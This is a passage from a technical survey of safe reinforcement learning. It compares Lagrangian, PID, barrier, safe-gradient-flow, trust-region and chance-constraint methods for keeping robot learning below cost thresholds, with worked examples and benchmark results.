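where each dot stands for a rate of change. This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls p back towards the threshold, and the bracket is the friction. Without the proportional term, the friction is 2λ, so there is none at all while λ is zero. The proportional term adds friction that doesn't depend on λ.

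With K_I = 1 and K_P = 10, the peak cost in the example falls from 0.312 to 0.188. The cost then falls slowly towards the threshold without swinging below it, and is still 0.134 at update 21, when the plain method is safe again. At rest, the proportional and derivative terms are zero and the integral term alone has to supply the multiplier of 1.58, so the net excess is the same as before. Setting K_I to 10 without a proportional term cuts the peak to 0.170 and the first run of unsafe policies from 18 to 6, but the next swing above the threshold comes at update 16 instead of 50.

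Stooke and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Safety Gym. Raising K_I made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but the return fell. With a very large K_I, the multiplier jumped between extremes in response to noise, which gave the agent little chance to learn the task. A proportional term removed most of the oscillation at moderate values of K_I and kept the return high. It also reduced the total violation during training over a wide range of K_I in all four environments where they measured it. The derivative term eliminated overshoot in a task where Doggo had to press buttons. Some of these tests were lenient, since the limit for Doggo was between 50 and 200 unsafe steps, compared with 25 in the original benchmark.

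They also dealt with two problems of scale. A large λ makes the whole gradient large, so they divided it by 1 + λ to keep the steps even. And if all rewards are ten times larger, the correct λ is also ten times larger and takes longer to reach. To correct for this, they multiplied the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to its own, which made learning nearly identical with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

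Other researchers have had less success with PID. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and a plain multiplier method, even after considerable tuning. On one car task, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without.

Part of the difficulty may be that the two updates use different information. According to *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026), three widely used implementations update the policy with a learned estimate of future cost but update λ with the raw measured cost. If the estimate is wrong, λ can respond correctly to the level of danger while the policy moves in an unhelpful direction. The same implementations use a step size for λ that is 117 to 167 times the policy's. This ratio shows that the defaults have little basis in the early convergence proofs, which required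 λ to change more slowly than the policy. It does not show that λ adapts faster, because the two step sizes have different units.

### Correcting by the distance to the threshold

Another way to deal with the delay is to leave the λ update alone and add an immediate correction to the policy update. Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO; Belouadah et al., ICML 2026) does this with a correction whose size depends on how far the policy is from the threshold in parameter space.

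Let g = J_C(θ) − d be the excess and ∇g its gradient. If the cost were a straight line, the shortest step back to the threshold would be

Δθ = −(g/‖∇g‖²) ∇g,

with length g/‖∇g‖. The same excess can thus call for very different steps. At p = 0.35 in the example, the excess is 0.0225 and the slope 0.7, so the estimated distance is 0.032, close to the true 0.034. With a slope of 0.07, it would be ten times as far. A plain multiplier method pushes hardest where the cost is steep, and a small step is enough there, so it tends to overshoot. Where the cost is flat it pushes too weakly.

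Estimated gradients are noisy, so CSPO aims to remove only a fraction α of the excess. It builds this into the objective as a penalty,

(α/2) · w · max(0, g)², with w = 1/‖∇g‖²,

where w stays fixed during each round of policy updates. The policy then follows the gradient

∇J − (λ + αw·max(0, g)) ∇g.

The bracket is the effective multiplier. Its second part appears as soon as the policy breaks the threshold and vanishes when the policy is safe again, while λ slowly adjusts toward its long-run value. For a safe policy, both the penalty and its gradient are zero, so CSPO has exactly the same KKT points as the original problem, and the correction doesn't shift the solution. Computing the correction takes one extra gradient per batch.

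In the example, with α = 0.85, the correction nearly triples the effective price at p = 0.35, from 0.0225 to 0.0615, but this is still far below 1.58, and the peak cost falls only from 0.312 to 0.289. Belouadah and colleagues prove that a small enough update lowers the cost if the excess is greater than δ/α, where δ is the largest possible product of the lengths of the reward and cost gradients. No value of p in the example satisfies this condition, so the learner still has to wait for λ to rise. The weight w makes the correction independent of the units of cost but not of the units of reward. Unless the software also normalises rewards, multiplying them all by ten makes the correction ten times weaker relative to them.

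CSPO also has a convergence theorem, which assumes that gradients are bounded and smooth and that a strictly safe policy exists. Under these assumptions, the idealised algorithm comes within ε of a KKT point after a number of updates proportional to 1/ε⁶. Halving ε therefore multiplies the bound by 64. The policy's step size has to shrink with ε⁴ but λ's does not, which reverses the older requirement that λ change more slowly than the policy. The theorem doesn't limit safety violations during training.

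### Time to recover

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, in the tests that also provided the earlier figures for CPO and PCPO. The cost limit was again 25. Besides the usual return and cost, they introduced three measures of what happens around a violation:

- violation frequency, the share of training epochs above the limit once the first 30 per cent of training is over;
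- time to safety, the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit;
- reward preservation, the return after recovery divided by the return before it.

The next table gives the average time to safety in epochs, followed by the number of violations, for runs of 500 epochs. APPO, like CSPO, adds a quadratic penalty to a learned multiplier, but it doesn't adjust the penalty to the slope of the cost.

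| Task | CSPO | APPO | PID | Plain multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | 3.1, 66 | 4.1, 116 | 6.5, 144 | 7.1, 112 |
| Point robot, buttons | 3.7, 104 | 5.2, 145 | 5.0, 125 | 5.1, 83 |
| Car, goals | 4.2, 117 | 4.4, 135 | 6.1, 148 | 7.2, 141 |
| Ant | 5.2, 123 | 4.6, 139 | 8.9, 135 | 14.0, 122 |
| Humanoid | 4.9, 101 | 4.2, 135 | 6.5, 124 | 9.7, 140 |
| Half-cheetah | 8.2, 40 | 3.2, 84 | 9.3, 118 | 26.3, 110 |
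| Hopper | 2.3, 13 | 3.0, 129 | 9.5, 114 | 20.7, 83 |

CSPO recovered faster than the plain multiplier method on all nine tasks, two of which, the swimmer and the button-pressing car, are not in the table. APPO recovered faster than CSPO on the ant, the humanoid and the half-cheetah. Belouadah and colleagues attribute this to CSPO's cautious updates where the cost function is steep. On the humanoid, for instance, CSPO needed 6.2 epochs to recover in steep regions and 2.3 in flat ones. Its return after a violation was usually within 1 per cent of its return beforehand, but it fell by about 4 per cent on the Point robot's button-pressing task and 9 per cent on the swimmer.

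CSPO still broke the limit between 13 and 123 times per task, and on the ant task it did so about as often as the plain method. Its correction starts only after a violation, so in the two-state example it would not prevent the step to p = 0.35. An augmented Lagrangian, the classical technique behind APPO, can start correcting slightly before the threshold, at a distance that depends on λ and the penalty factor.

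### How the methods compare now

In the final results, CSPO had the highest return on the navigation tasks among the methods that met the limit on all four, with costs between 23.4 and 24.4. The plain multiplier method was close behind when the Point robot drove to goals, with a return of 21.8 against CSPO's 23.8, but it slightly exceeded the limit with the car. On the half-cheetah, CSPO earned 2,008, while FOCOPS, another multiplier method without second-order calculations, earned 2,871 at a safe cost of 20.3.

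PID control had the most uneven results. Its return on the half-cheetah was 2,798, about 50% more than the plain method's, but only 6.4 on the task where the Point robot drives to goals. PID control shortened recovery on seven of the nine tasks, as the theory predicts, so the low navigation returns may reflect settings that suited running robots better. CSPO's results may also depend on its settings, since it used an α of 0.85 for the running tasks and 0.3 for navigation. A rule that sets α automatically from the size of the violation controlled costs about as well as the tuned values but didn't consistently earn more reward.

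Much of the other recent work also tries to make λ react faster or swing less. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats everything that changes the cost, including the agent's own learning, as a single disturbance. Its controller estimates this disturbance and adjusts λ to compensate. The plain and PID updates are special cases of this rule. So far, it has been tested only in simulation. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists further remedies, such as correcting errors in the learned cost estimate or adding a term that keeps λ from swinging. With such a term and some conditions on the gradients, the latest policy converges to the optimum, whereas many older proofs covered only an average over all policies.

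Giving each state its own multiplier would allow stricter constraints than a limit on the average. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second neural network to set these multipliers, but finds that this worsens the oscillation because updates made for one state also change the multipliers of others. It therefore adds a quadratic penalty that responds immediately, as APPO does.

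All of these methods assume a fixed correct multiplier. If a robot is damaged or moves to new terrain, the correct multiplier changes, and the learner commits new safety violations while finding it again. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested how methods handle such changes, using a simulated half-cheetah and ant under a speed limit. Every million steps, the simulator removed or restored part of the robot's body. In a third benchmark, a robot arm switched between household tasks and had to avoid tipping over a coffee mug. Existing methods generally failed to stay safe while also remembering how to handle earlier conditions, and the researchers' two algorithms only partly solved the problem.

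## Barriers and safe gradient flow: keeping every update inside the threshold

A learned multiplier usually rises only after the agent has run an unsafe policy. Barrier methods instead start from a safe policy and penalize cost more heavily as the policy approaches the safety threshold, so the penalty is strongest just before a violation.

### The log barrier

The most common barrier uses the logarithm of the margin, d − J_C(θ), which is the part of the permitted cost that the policy leaves unused. The learner maximises

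J(θ) + η log(d − J_C(θ)),

where η is a small positive number chosen by the engineer. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the margin shrinks to zero, and it has no value for an unsafe policy. The gradient of the whole expression is

∇J − η/(d − J_C) · ∇J_C,

so the fraction η/(d − J_C) takes the place of the multiplier λ. It needs no update of its own because it depends only on the current margin.

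In the two-state example with a shared parameter, this gradient is zero at p = √(η² + 0.1) − η. With η = 0.1, the learner settles at p ≈ 0.232, where the cost return is 0.054. With η = 0.01, it settles at p ≈ 0.306, where the cost return is 0.094 and the barrier's weight on cost is 1.63, close to the correct multiplier of 1.58. The two policies fall short of the best safe return, 0.316, by 0.085 and 0.0098 respectively, each slightly less than η.

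In *IPO*, Liu, Ding and Liu (2019) brought this idea from classical optimisation into deep reinforcement learning by adding a log barrier to PPO's objective. They prove that the barrier lowers the optimum by at most η per constraint. However, the proof assumes that any point where the Lagrangian's gradient is zero maximises the Lagrangian, which need not be true for a neural network.

In Liu and colleagues' tests with a simulated point robot and a half-cheetah, IPO earned more reward than CPO at a lower cost. When they raised the limit in the Gather task from 0.1 bombs hit per run to 1, both methods earned about as much as unconstrained learners. CPO's cost rose to the new limit, while IPO's fell to about 0.25, because a barrier, unlike a plain constraint, favours a wider margin even when the policy is already safe.

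In IPO, the engineer chooses the step size, and a long step can cross the barrier. With η = 0.01 and a fixed step size of 0.2, the learner in the example would go from p = 0.2 to 0.387, where the cost is 0.15 and the logarithm is undefined. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025), a survey, attributes the safety of a later log-barrier method to the barrier together with a safe start, a prescribed step size and rules for sampling.

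### How far the learner may move

Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022) introduced that later method in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) adapted the method's step-size rule to CMDPs and proved that, with high probability, every policy the learner produces is safe.

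Let m be the current margin, s the slope of the cost return along the planned update (ignoring its sign), and M an upper limit on the curvature of the return and the cost return. A move of length r uses up at most sr + Mr²/2 of the margin. The rule requires

r ≤ m / (√(Mm) + 2s),

and inserting this value shows that one update can never use more than half of the margin. A further limit makes sure that the barrier objective rises. For a single constraint, the step size may not exceed 1/M̂, where

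M̂ = M + 10Mη/m + 8ηs²/m².

The learner doesn't know the margin m and the slope s exactly, so to be cautious it uses a low estimate of m and a high estimate of s. Sampling error then tends to shorten the step.

The curvature in the example is M = 2. With exact estimates and η = 0.01, a learner at p = 0.2 moves by 0.052, 0.028, 0.011 and 0.0045, reaching p = 0.296. The steps shrink quickly because M̂ grows with the inverse square of the margin.

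### Assumptions and sample complexity

Ni and Kamgarpour's proof requires the logarithm of the action probabilities to have bounded first and second derivatives, as it does for a softmax policy or a Gaussian policy with clipped actions. The learner must also start from a known policy with a positive margin. At every policy near the threshold, some direction must increase all the near-zero margins at a rate of at least ℓ. Without such a direction, policies can come within about e^(−1/η) of the threshold. For η = 0.01 that is e^(−100), and no realistic number of runs would be enough to distinguish such a policy from an unsafe one.

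If these conditions hold and each batch is large enough, the margin stays above cη at every update, for a constant c that depends on the problem. For one constraint,

c = ℓ(1−γ)² / (9.3 M_g),

where M_g is the largest possible length of ∇log π. With γ = 0.99, ℓ = 0.6, M_g = 1 and η = 0.01, the guaranteed margin is less than a ten-millionth. The policy is provably safe, but only just.

The guarantee on reward also assumes that the policy stays random enough to keep exploring and that the policy class is rich enough. Softmax policies violate the first assumption as they become deterministic. Under these assumptions, the last policy's return is within roughly ε of the best safe return, apart from an error due to the limits of the policy class. Ni and Kamgarpour note that the general analysis by Usmanova and colleagues would guarantee only reaching a point where the gradient is nearly zero.

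The number of runs grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the permitted loss requires 64 times as many. For the best comparable multiplier method it grows as 1/ε⁴, but that method guarantees only that the average violation is zero. The bound depends even more strongly on the discount factor γ, because with one constraint it contains the factor (1−γ)^(−22). At γ = 0.9 this factor is 10²², and each further constraint multiplies it by 10¹².

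Ni and Kamgarpour's experiment suggests that typical problems need far fewer runs than the bound requires. An agent had to cross a 6 × 6 grid while limiting its time in two marked strips, with γ = 0.7. The discount factor alone contributes about 6 × 10¹⁷ to the bound here, yet the provably safe method came within 0.02 of the threshold after 12 million runs (4,000 updates of 3,000 runs each). It stayed safe without step-size tuning. IPO and a multiplier method also stayed safe, but only after the researchers tuned their step sizes by hand. Once tuned, IPO learned faster than the provably safe method and ended closer to the best return.

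None of the three methods is completely reliable in practice. Ni and Kamgarpour write that estimation errors can occasionally produce an unsafe policy. When this happens, they return to an earlier policy, collect more runs and take a shorter step.

### Sampling error near the threshold

A log barrier needs the most accurate data where the margin is smallest, because its gradient divides by the margin. With η = 0.01, the correct weight on the cost gradient is 0.17 at p = 0.2 and 1 at p = 0.3. Suppose the learner estimates the cost return from 10,000 runs and is off by up to one standard error. The estimated weight then lies between 0.16 and 0.17 at p = 0.2, but between 0.78 and 1.40 at p = 0.3. With only 1,000 runs at p = 0.3, an error of one standard error can raise it above 10.

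*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) works out how accurate the estimates of the cost gradient and the margin m must be. The barrier multiplies an error in the cost gradient by η/m and an error in the margin by η/m². Since the guaranteed margin is proportional to η, the gradient has to be accurate to within about η and the margin to within about η². The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so estimating the margin alone takes a number of runs per update proportional to 1/η⁴.

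Chen and colleagues' method estimates gradients by nudging the parameters in random directions and comparing the results, so the agent has to run the nudged policies too. The usual definition of safe training doesn't cover these, because it applies only to the main sequence of policies. Chen and colleagues therefore keep each nudge small enough to use up at most half of the guaranteed margin, and prove that every policy the agent runs is safe with high probability.

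They compared the barrier method with a multiplier method on a random problem with six states and three constraints. In 2,000 updates with each of ten random seeds, the barrier method never ran an unsafe policy, and the smallest margin of any policy it ran, including the nudged ones, was 0.048. About two thirds of the policies the multiplier method ran were unsafe, but it ended closer to the best return. The same trade-off appeared in a test on a language model with eight trainable parameters.

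### Safe gradient flow

A log barrier with a fixed η always stops short of the best safe policy. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) avoids this with a method called reinforcement learning-based safe gradient flow (RL-SGF), which adds no barrier term to the return and instead limits how much of the margin each update can use. "Anytime" means that an engineer can stop training after any update and still have a safe policy.

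Each update solves a small quadratic problem for the change in the parameters, x:

maximise ∇J·x − ‖x‖²/(2h)

subject to αh(J_C − d) + ∇J_C·x + ‖x‖²/(2h) ≤ 0.

Here h is a step size and α controls how fast the policy may approach the threshold. To see why the next policy is safe, let L be an upper limit on the curvature of the cost return. The new cost is then at most J_C + ∇J_C·x + L‖x‖²/2. Combining this with the constraint gives

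new margin ≥ (1 − αh)(d − J_C) + ½(1/h − L)‖x‖².

If h is below both 1/L and 1/α, neither term on the right can be negative for a safe policy, so the next policy is safe too. An update can use up at most a fraction αh of the margin.

The solution has a simple geometry. The permitted changes fill a ball with its centre at −h∇J_C and a radius of hR, where

R = √( ‖∇J_C‖² + 2α(d − J_C) ).

If the ordinary gradient step h∇J lies inside the ball, the learner takes it. Otherwise it moves to the nearest point of the ball, which is

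x = h/(1+u) · (∇J − u∇J_C), with u = max(0, ‖∇J + ∇J_C‖/R − 1).

Mestres and colleagues point out that u acts as a Lagrange multiplier, but the learner recalculates it from the current policy. Like CPO's multiplier, it needs no starting value.

In the two-state example, take p = 0.2, α = 1 and h = 0.1. The ordinary step of 0.1 would be safe, since it leads to p = 0.3 and a cost of 0.09. But the formula gives u ≈ 1.65 and a step of only 0.013, because αh = 0.1 limits each update to a tenth of the remaining margin. It takes 23 updates to reach p ≈ 0.307. Larger values that still satisfy the theorem, such as h = 0.4 and α = 2.4, would allow a first step of 0.108. With either choice, p approaches 0.316 rather than a point short of it, and u approaches the correct multiplier of 1.58.

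### The number of episodes for a safe next policy

With estimated costs and gradients, safety becomes a matter of probability. Let m′ be the guaranteed new margin from the inequality above, calculated from the estimates and divided by 1 + ‖x‖. Mestres and colleagues show that the next policy is safe with probability at least 1 − 2δ if the number of episodes N exceeds both

2σ² ln(1/δ) / m′² and 2nσ_g² ln(n/δ) / m′²,

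where n is the number of parameters, σ limits the cost return of one episode and σ_g limits each component of a gradient sample. Because m′ depends on the data, the learner keeps collecting episodes until N is large enough.

In the example, the condition on the cost estimate alone requires about 2,500 episodes at p = 0.2 and 91,000 at p = 0.3 for 95 per cent confidence.

Mestres and colleagues tested RL-SGF in a 10 × 10 square with five obstacles. One simulated robot could move in any direction and started with a hand-made policy that pointed away from the obstacles. The other drove on wheels and started with random parameters, which usually made it unsafe. The researchers started the multiplier at either 0 or 4. The table shows the average return at the end of training (closer to zero is better) and the share of policies during training whose estimated cost was within the limit, across five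 random seeds.

| Robot | RL-SGF | CPO | Multiplier from 4 | Multiplier from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves in any direction | −40.0, 99.96% | −41.3, 99.88% | −55.5, 85.4% | −53.0, 26.7% |
| Drives on wheels | −48.0, 99.83% | −61.5, 99.72% | −60.7, 83.3% | −60.5, 2.2% |

RL-SGF was about as safe as CPO and got more reward, particularly with the wheeled robot. However, the comparison used a simplified version of CPO that measured distance between parameters instead of between policies.

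The guarantee doesn't cover these runs. The researchers used 100 episodes per update for the first robot, but the condition on the cost estimate would require almost 300,000, even with a short step and the largest margin possible in this task. The results were still good, and even with only 10 episodes per update, under 0.4 per cent of the policies appeared unsafe. Mestres and colleagues reasonably conclude that their bounds may be conservative.

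The limit was also lenient. Under the paper's formula, a policy that meets the constraint could hit an obstacle in up to half of its runs, even without discounting. The setting for the wheeled robot was five times looser, so the formula no longer limits collisions.

### A trust region with a barrier

Constrained TRPO, or C-TRPO, builds the barrier into the trust region. In CPO, the cost constraint has no effect until a step would cross it. C-TRPO adds a second term to the KL divergence, so that changes which use up the margin count as large. If z is the share of the current margin that a candidate policy would leave, a log barrier gives the condition

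average D_KL + β(z − 1 − ln z) ≤ δ.

The second term is zero if the margin stays the same, and it grows without limit as z approaches zero. With exact costs, no policy at or above the threshold can satisfy the condition. The update is nearly the same as CPO's when β is small and allows hardly any increase in cost when β is large.

With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, an update can use at most 13.5 per cent of the margin. In the example, a learner at p = 0.2 therefore moves to p ≈ 0.219, whereas CPO moves it to 0.257. Because the barrier limits each step without changing the objective, the learner can still approach the best safe policy.

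*Embedding Safety into RL* acknowledges that a learner can't calculate z exactly, because that would require the candidate's true cost, so C-TRPO uses the same surrogate as CPO. In the two-state example, the surrogate's error shrinks with the square of the step and the steps shrink with the margin, so a learner with exact estimates never crosses the threshold. In general, though, the theorem that training never leaves the safe set applies only in the limit of infinitely small updates with exact gradients. For finite updates, the paper proves a worst-case bound like CPO's, made slightly tighter by the barrier term.

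The experiments also used a different barrier function, φ(m) = m log m, because it performed better. With this function, the barrier term in the practical update stays finite up to the threshold. The algorithm rejects any forecast beyond the threshold.

If sampling errors make the policy unsafe anyway, C-TRPO ignores the reward and lowers the cost, as CPO does. It continues until the cost is below 80 per cent of the threshold. Without this margin, a learner that starts out unsafe can get stuck at the edge of the safe region.

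C-TRPO was tested on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five random seeds each. The tests summed each policy's cost above the limit over training, counting safe policies as zero. C-TRPO's total was 244 on the ant task, compared with 1,324 for CPO. It was 105 compared with 1,142 on the half-cheetah, and 1,056 compared with 3,568 on the hopper. The two methods had similar totals when a point robot drove to goals or pushed a box, and C-TRPO's was slightly higher on the humanoid and on a task where a car pressed buttons. C-TRPO's final cost exceeded 25 on three of the four navigation tasks. The reshaped trust region therefore reduced violations on most running tasks but did not keep training inside the threshold.

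Part of the improvement comes from the recovery rule, which also made CPO safer when the researchers added it. But C-TRPO without the rule still had less total excess cost than CPO with it. Accurate cost estimates also mattered, since violations on the ant task increased as the researchers added more noise to the estimates.

### Following the central path

As η falls to zero, the solutions of the log-barrier problem trace a curve, called the central path, that ends at the best safe policy. In the two-state example, it passes through p = 0.049 at η = 1, 0.232 at η = 0.1 and 0.306 at η = 0.01. C-TRPO approximately follows such a path without setting η, because its barrier moves with the policy.

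Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, present a simpler version for PPO, called C3PO. It needs neither the matrix calculations of a trust-region method nor a separate recovery step. The learner forecasts the increase in cost from the current policy's data and subtracts the penalty

κ · max(0, forecast increase − w · margin)

from the PPO objective. With w = 0.05, as in the experiments, an update can use 5 per cent of the margin before any penalty applies. In the example, the learner could go from p = 0.2 to 0.2075. If the policy is already unsafe, the penalty covers the whole forecast excess over the threshold, so the method also works from an unsafe start.

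If κ is at least as large as the correct multiplier for the update, the penalised problem has the same solution as one with a hard limit, so the exact multiplier isn't needed. But this result applies to the forecast cost, and C3PO has no guarantee about the true cost.

Milosevic and colleagues aim mainly for a safe final policy. They argue that staying away from the threshold early in training also helps the agent achieve a higher return, because an agent that reaches the edge of the safe region too soon may get stuck at a poor policy there. They report the final return, followed by the final cost, on the same eight tasks.

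| Task | C3PO | C-TRPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,043, 15.0 | 3,019, 13.2 | 3,106, 25.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,458, 13.3 | 2,841, 12.1 | 2,824, 23.1 |
| Humanoid | 5,389, 1.2 | 5,746, 12.2 | 5,569, 16.2 |
| Hopper | 1,674, 9.9 | 1,621, 17.7 | 1,696, 25.7 |
| Racing car, circle | 25.9, 5.0 | 29.5, 20.2 | 29.8, 23.1 |
| Point robot, goals | 23.8, 37.9 | 19.3, 23.3 | 20.4, 28.2 |
| Point robot, pushing | 4.5, 20.2 | 1.0, 25.3 | 0.7, 28.9 |
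| Car, buttons | 2.3, 53.4 | 1.1, 34.0 | 1.1, 33.5 |

C3PO finished well below the limit on the running and circle tasks but reached more than twice the limit on the button task. Its policy for the goal-seeking robot was also unsafe, despite a high return. The pushing task best supports the argument about early caution, since C3PO was safe there and its return was several times that of the other methods. But its return was also five times that of unconstrained PPO, which suggests that something other than its approach to the threshold helped. Results on this task varied a lot between seeds.

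### Unknown curvature

The guarantees of Ni and Kamgarpour, Chen and colleagues, and Mestres and colleagues all depend on an upper limit on curvature, which lets the learner take its first step toward policies it has little data about. A policy with p = 0.01 reaches the hazard in one run out of 10,000, so its data contain almost no information about the danger in state B. If the engineer knows that the curvature is at most 2, the log-barrier rule with η = 0.01 still allows a move to p ≈ 0.215, where the cost is 0.046. If the engineer assumes a limit of 0.2 instead, the same rule allows a move to p ≈ 0.56, where the cost is three times the threshold.

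For some policy classes, theory gives a safe value, such as the revised limit on which Papini and colleagues base their step sizes. In the earlier example with γ = 0.99, that limit was 20,000, so RL-SGF would need a step size h below 0.00005. The navigation experiments used step sizes of 0.5 and 0.1, so the researchers probably did not choose them with a worst-case formula.

Ni and Kamgarpour suggest estimating the curvature from sampled runs if theory gives no value. This estimate is least reliable where the learner most needs it. At p = 0.01, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of 3,000 runs enters the hazard. If none does, every recorded cost is zero, and so is the estimated curvature of the cost return.

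### A safe policy to start from

These methods can keep every policy in training safe only if the first one is safe. Engineers can sometimes write a safe first policy by hand, as Mestres and colleagues did for the robot that could move in any direction. For the wheeled robot, the only safe policy they could easily find was to stand still, which violates their theory's assumption that every action has a positive probability. For language models, Chen and colleagues suggest starting from a model that has already been fine-tuned on examples and is known to meet every threshold with some margin.

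The learner also has to know that the policy is safe, so someone must have tested it or derived its safety from a model of the system. The margin must also be large enough for the estimates to confirm that the policy is safe.

The logarithm in IPO and in Ni and Kamgarpour's method is undefined for an unsafe policy, so a learner that starts from one needs a different rule to reach the safe region. RL-SGF can start slightly above the threshold, but its quadratic problem has a solution only if the excess is at most ‖∇J_C‖²/(2α). In the two-state example, the excess at p = 0.5 is 0.15. With α = 1 and h = 0.1, the problem has a solution, but the update removes only about a tenth of the excess. Each later update removes about a tenth of what remains, so with exact estimates the cost approaches the threshold from above and every policy on the way is unsafe. The wheeled robot's setting of α = 9 would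 lower the cost faster near the threshold, but the problem would have no solution at p = 0.5.

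## Limiting the chance of an unsafe run

A threshold on average cost doesn't limit how many runs go wrong. Safety Gym's usual limit, for instance, allows an average of 25 unsafe steps in a run of 1,000. Suppose that policy A spends exactly 25 steps in a hazard in every run. Policy B has no unsafe steps in 39 runs out of 40, but in the fortieth it gets stuck in a hazard for all 1,000 steps. Both policies have an average cost of 25, but the chance of an unsafe run is 100 per cent for A and 2.5 per cent for B.

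The better policy depends on what damage an unsafe step does. If one unsafe step means a collision with a person, A is far worse. If the cost measures wear on a motor that burns out after 30 unsafe steps, A never ruins the motor and B ruins it in 2.5 per cent of runs. An engineer can therefore limit either the chance that a run ever leaves a safe set of states or the chance that its total cost exceeds some amount.

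For the first kind of limit, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy (1−δ)-safe if

Pr(s_t is in the safe set for every t from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − δ.

In this section, δ is the permitted chance of an unsafe run, not the size of a trust region. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this limit a joint chance constraint, because a single probability covers all time steps. They consider it hard to solve directly, and most of the earlier work they survey relied on approximations or extra assumptions, such as known linear dynamics.

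### A distribution over policies for a tracked rover

In 2016, Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues, in *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints*, applied such a limit to a search-and-rescue rover that drives on tracks and tilts its flippers to climb over obstacles. Their method, constrained relative entropy policy search, doesn't adjust a single set of parameters. It maintains a probability distribution q over parameter vectors θ. For each run, the learner draws one θ and follows that fixed, deterministic policy to the end. A simulator then reports the reward R(θ) and the safety S(θ), which is 1 for a safe run and 0 for an unsafe one. The next distribution p solves

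maximise E_p[R] subject to E_p[1 − S] ≤ δ and KL(p, q) ≤ ε.

The first constraint limits the share of unsafe policies among those the learner will draw. The second is a trust region like CPO's, except that it compares distributions over parameters instead of over actions. With a multiplier λ for safety and κ for the KL limit, the solution is

p(θ) ∝ q(θ) · exp( (R(θ) + λS(θ)) / κ ).

The learner never has to predict which states a new policy will visit, because every policy it reweights has already run in the simulator.

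Suppose 40 per cent of the sampled policies are safe and earn 0.7, and the rest are unsafe and earn 0.9. Without the safety constraint, λ is zero and the distribution shifts towards the unsafe policies. Raising the safe share to 80 per cent requires multiplying the weight of a safe policy by six relative to an unsafe one, a change with a KL divergence of 0.33. If the limit is 0.1, a single update can raise the safe share to at most 62 per cent, so the learner needs two updates. A learner that starts with mostly unsafe policies can't satisfy the safety constraint immediately.

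The samples are only useful if the simulator's safety labels are right. Pecka and colleagues therefore require a pessimistic simulator, which may label a safe policy unsafe but never an unsafe policy safe. An engineer can aim for this by adding noise to the simulator's inputs and outputs, or by trying several values for an uncertain quantity, such as the tracks' grip on soil, and keeping the worst outcome. For the rover, a run counted as unsafe if the robot tipped over, hit the ground or an obstacle hard, or struck something with a delicate part such as a sensor.

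The task was to drive over a wooden pallet, and the reward was the distance covered in 30 seconds. The policy set the angles of the front and rear flippers from the robot's pitch and the height of the terrain just ahead. It had six parameters, three for each pair of flippers. Training took 10 to 30 iterations of about 150 simulated runs each.

Pecka and colleagues required 80% of policies to be safe, but they report that the actual share was usually lower. One reason was that a normal distribution over the parameters described the shape of the safe region poorly. Drawing directly from the reweighted samples worked better. The constraint still made a large difference. In two experiments without it, the safe share quickly fell to almost zero, as the policies crossed the pallet faster but hit the ground too hard.

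The researchers checked each policy in the simulator before running it on the real robot, so missing the target didn't expose the robot to the unsafe policies. If only 40 per cent of draws are safe, finding ten safe policies takes about 25 draws. The simulator check therefore protected the robot, and the constraint on the distribution mainly saved computing time by reducing the number of draws to check.

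The learner then completed two more iterations of ten real runs each. The average reward was 0.80 in the simulator, 0.73 in the first real iteration and 0.85 in the second, so real data corrected the simulator's errors about reward. The simulator's errors about safety are harder to detect. The researchers estimated the robot's masses and friction by hand and assumed that the result was pessimistic enough. They describe the learning process as safe, but 20 safe runs establish with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than 14 per cent.

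### The gradient of the safety probability

Sampling whole parameter vectors works for six parameters but becomes impractical for the thousands in a neural network, where a gradient is more useful. Let G be 1 if every state in a run is safe and 0 otherwise. The safety probability is the expected value of G.

The probability of a particular run is the product of its starting probability, its action probabilities and its transition probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on θ, and the logarithm turns their product into a sum, so

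∇Pr(run) = Pr(run) · Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t).

Multiplying by G and adding up over all possible runs gives

∇Pr(safe) = E[ G · Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ],

where t goes from 0 to T − 1, because the last action affects no state within the run. The unknown transition probabilities have dropped out, as they do in the ordinary policy gradient.

The formula holds in the two-state example if the hazard counts as an unsafe state. The agent stops in A with probability 1 − p, and the sum of gradients is −1/(1 − p). With probability p(1 − p) it takes the detour and avoids the hazard, and the sum is 1/p − 1/(1 − p). In the remaining runs G is zero. The expected value is −1 + (1 − p) − p = −2p, which is the derivative of the safety probability, 1 − p².

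Chen and colleagues prove the result by a longer, step-by-step recursion and present it as the first explicit gradient for constraints of this kind. It is less new than this suggests, because applying the standard policy gradient with a reward of 1 at the end of each fully safe run gives the same formula.

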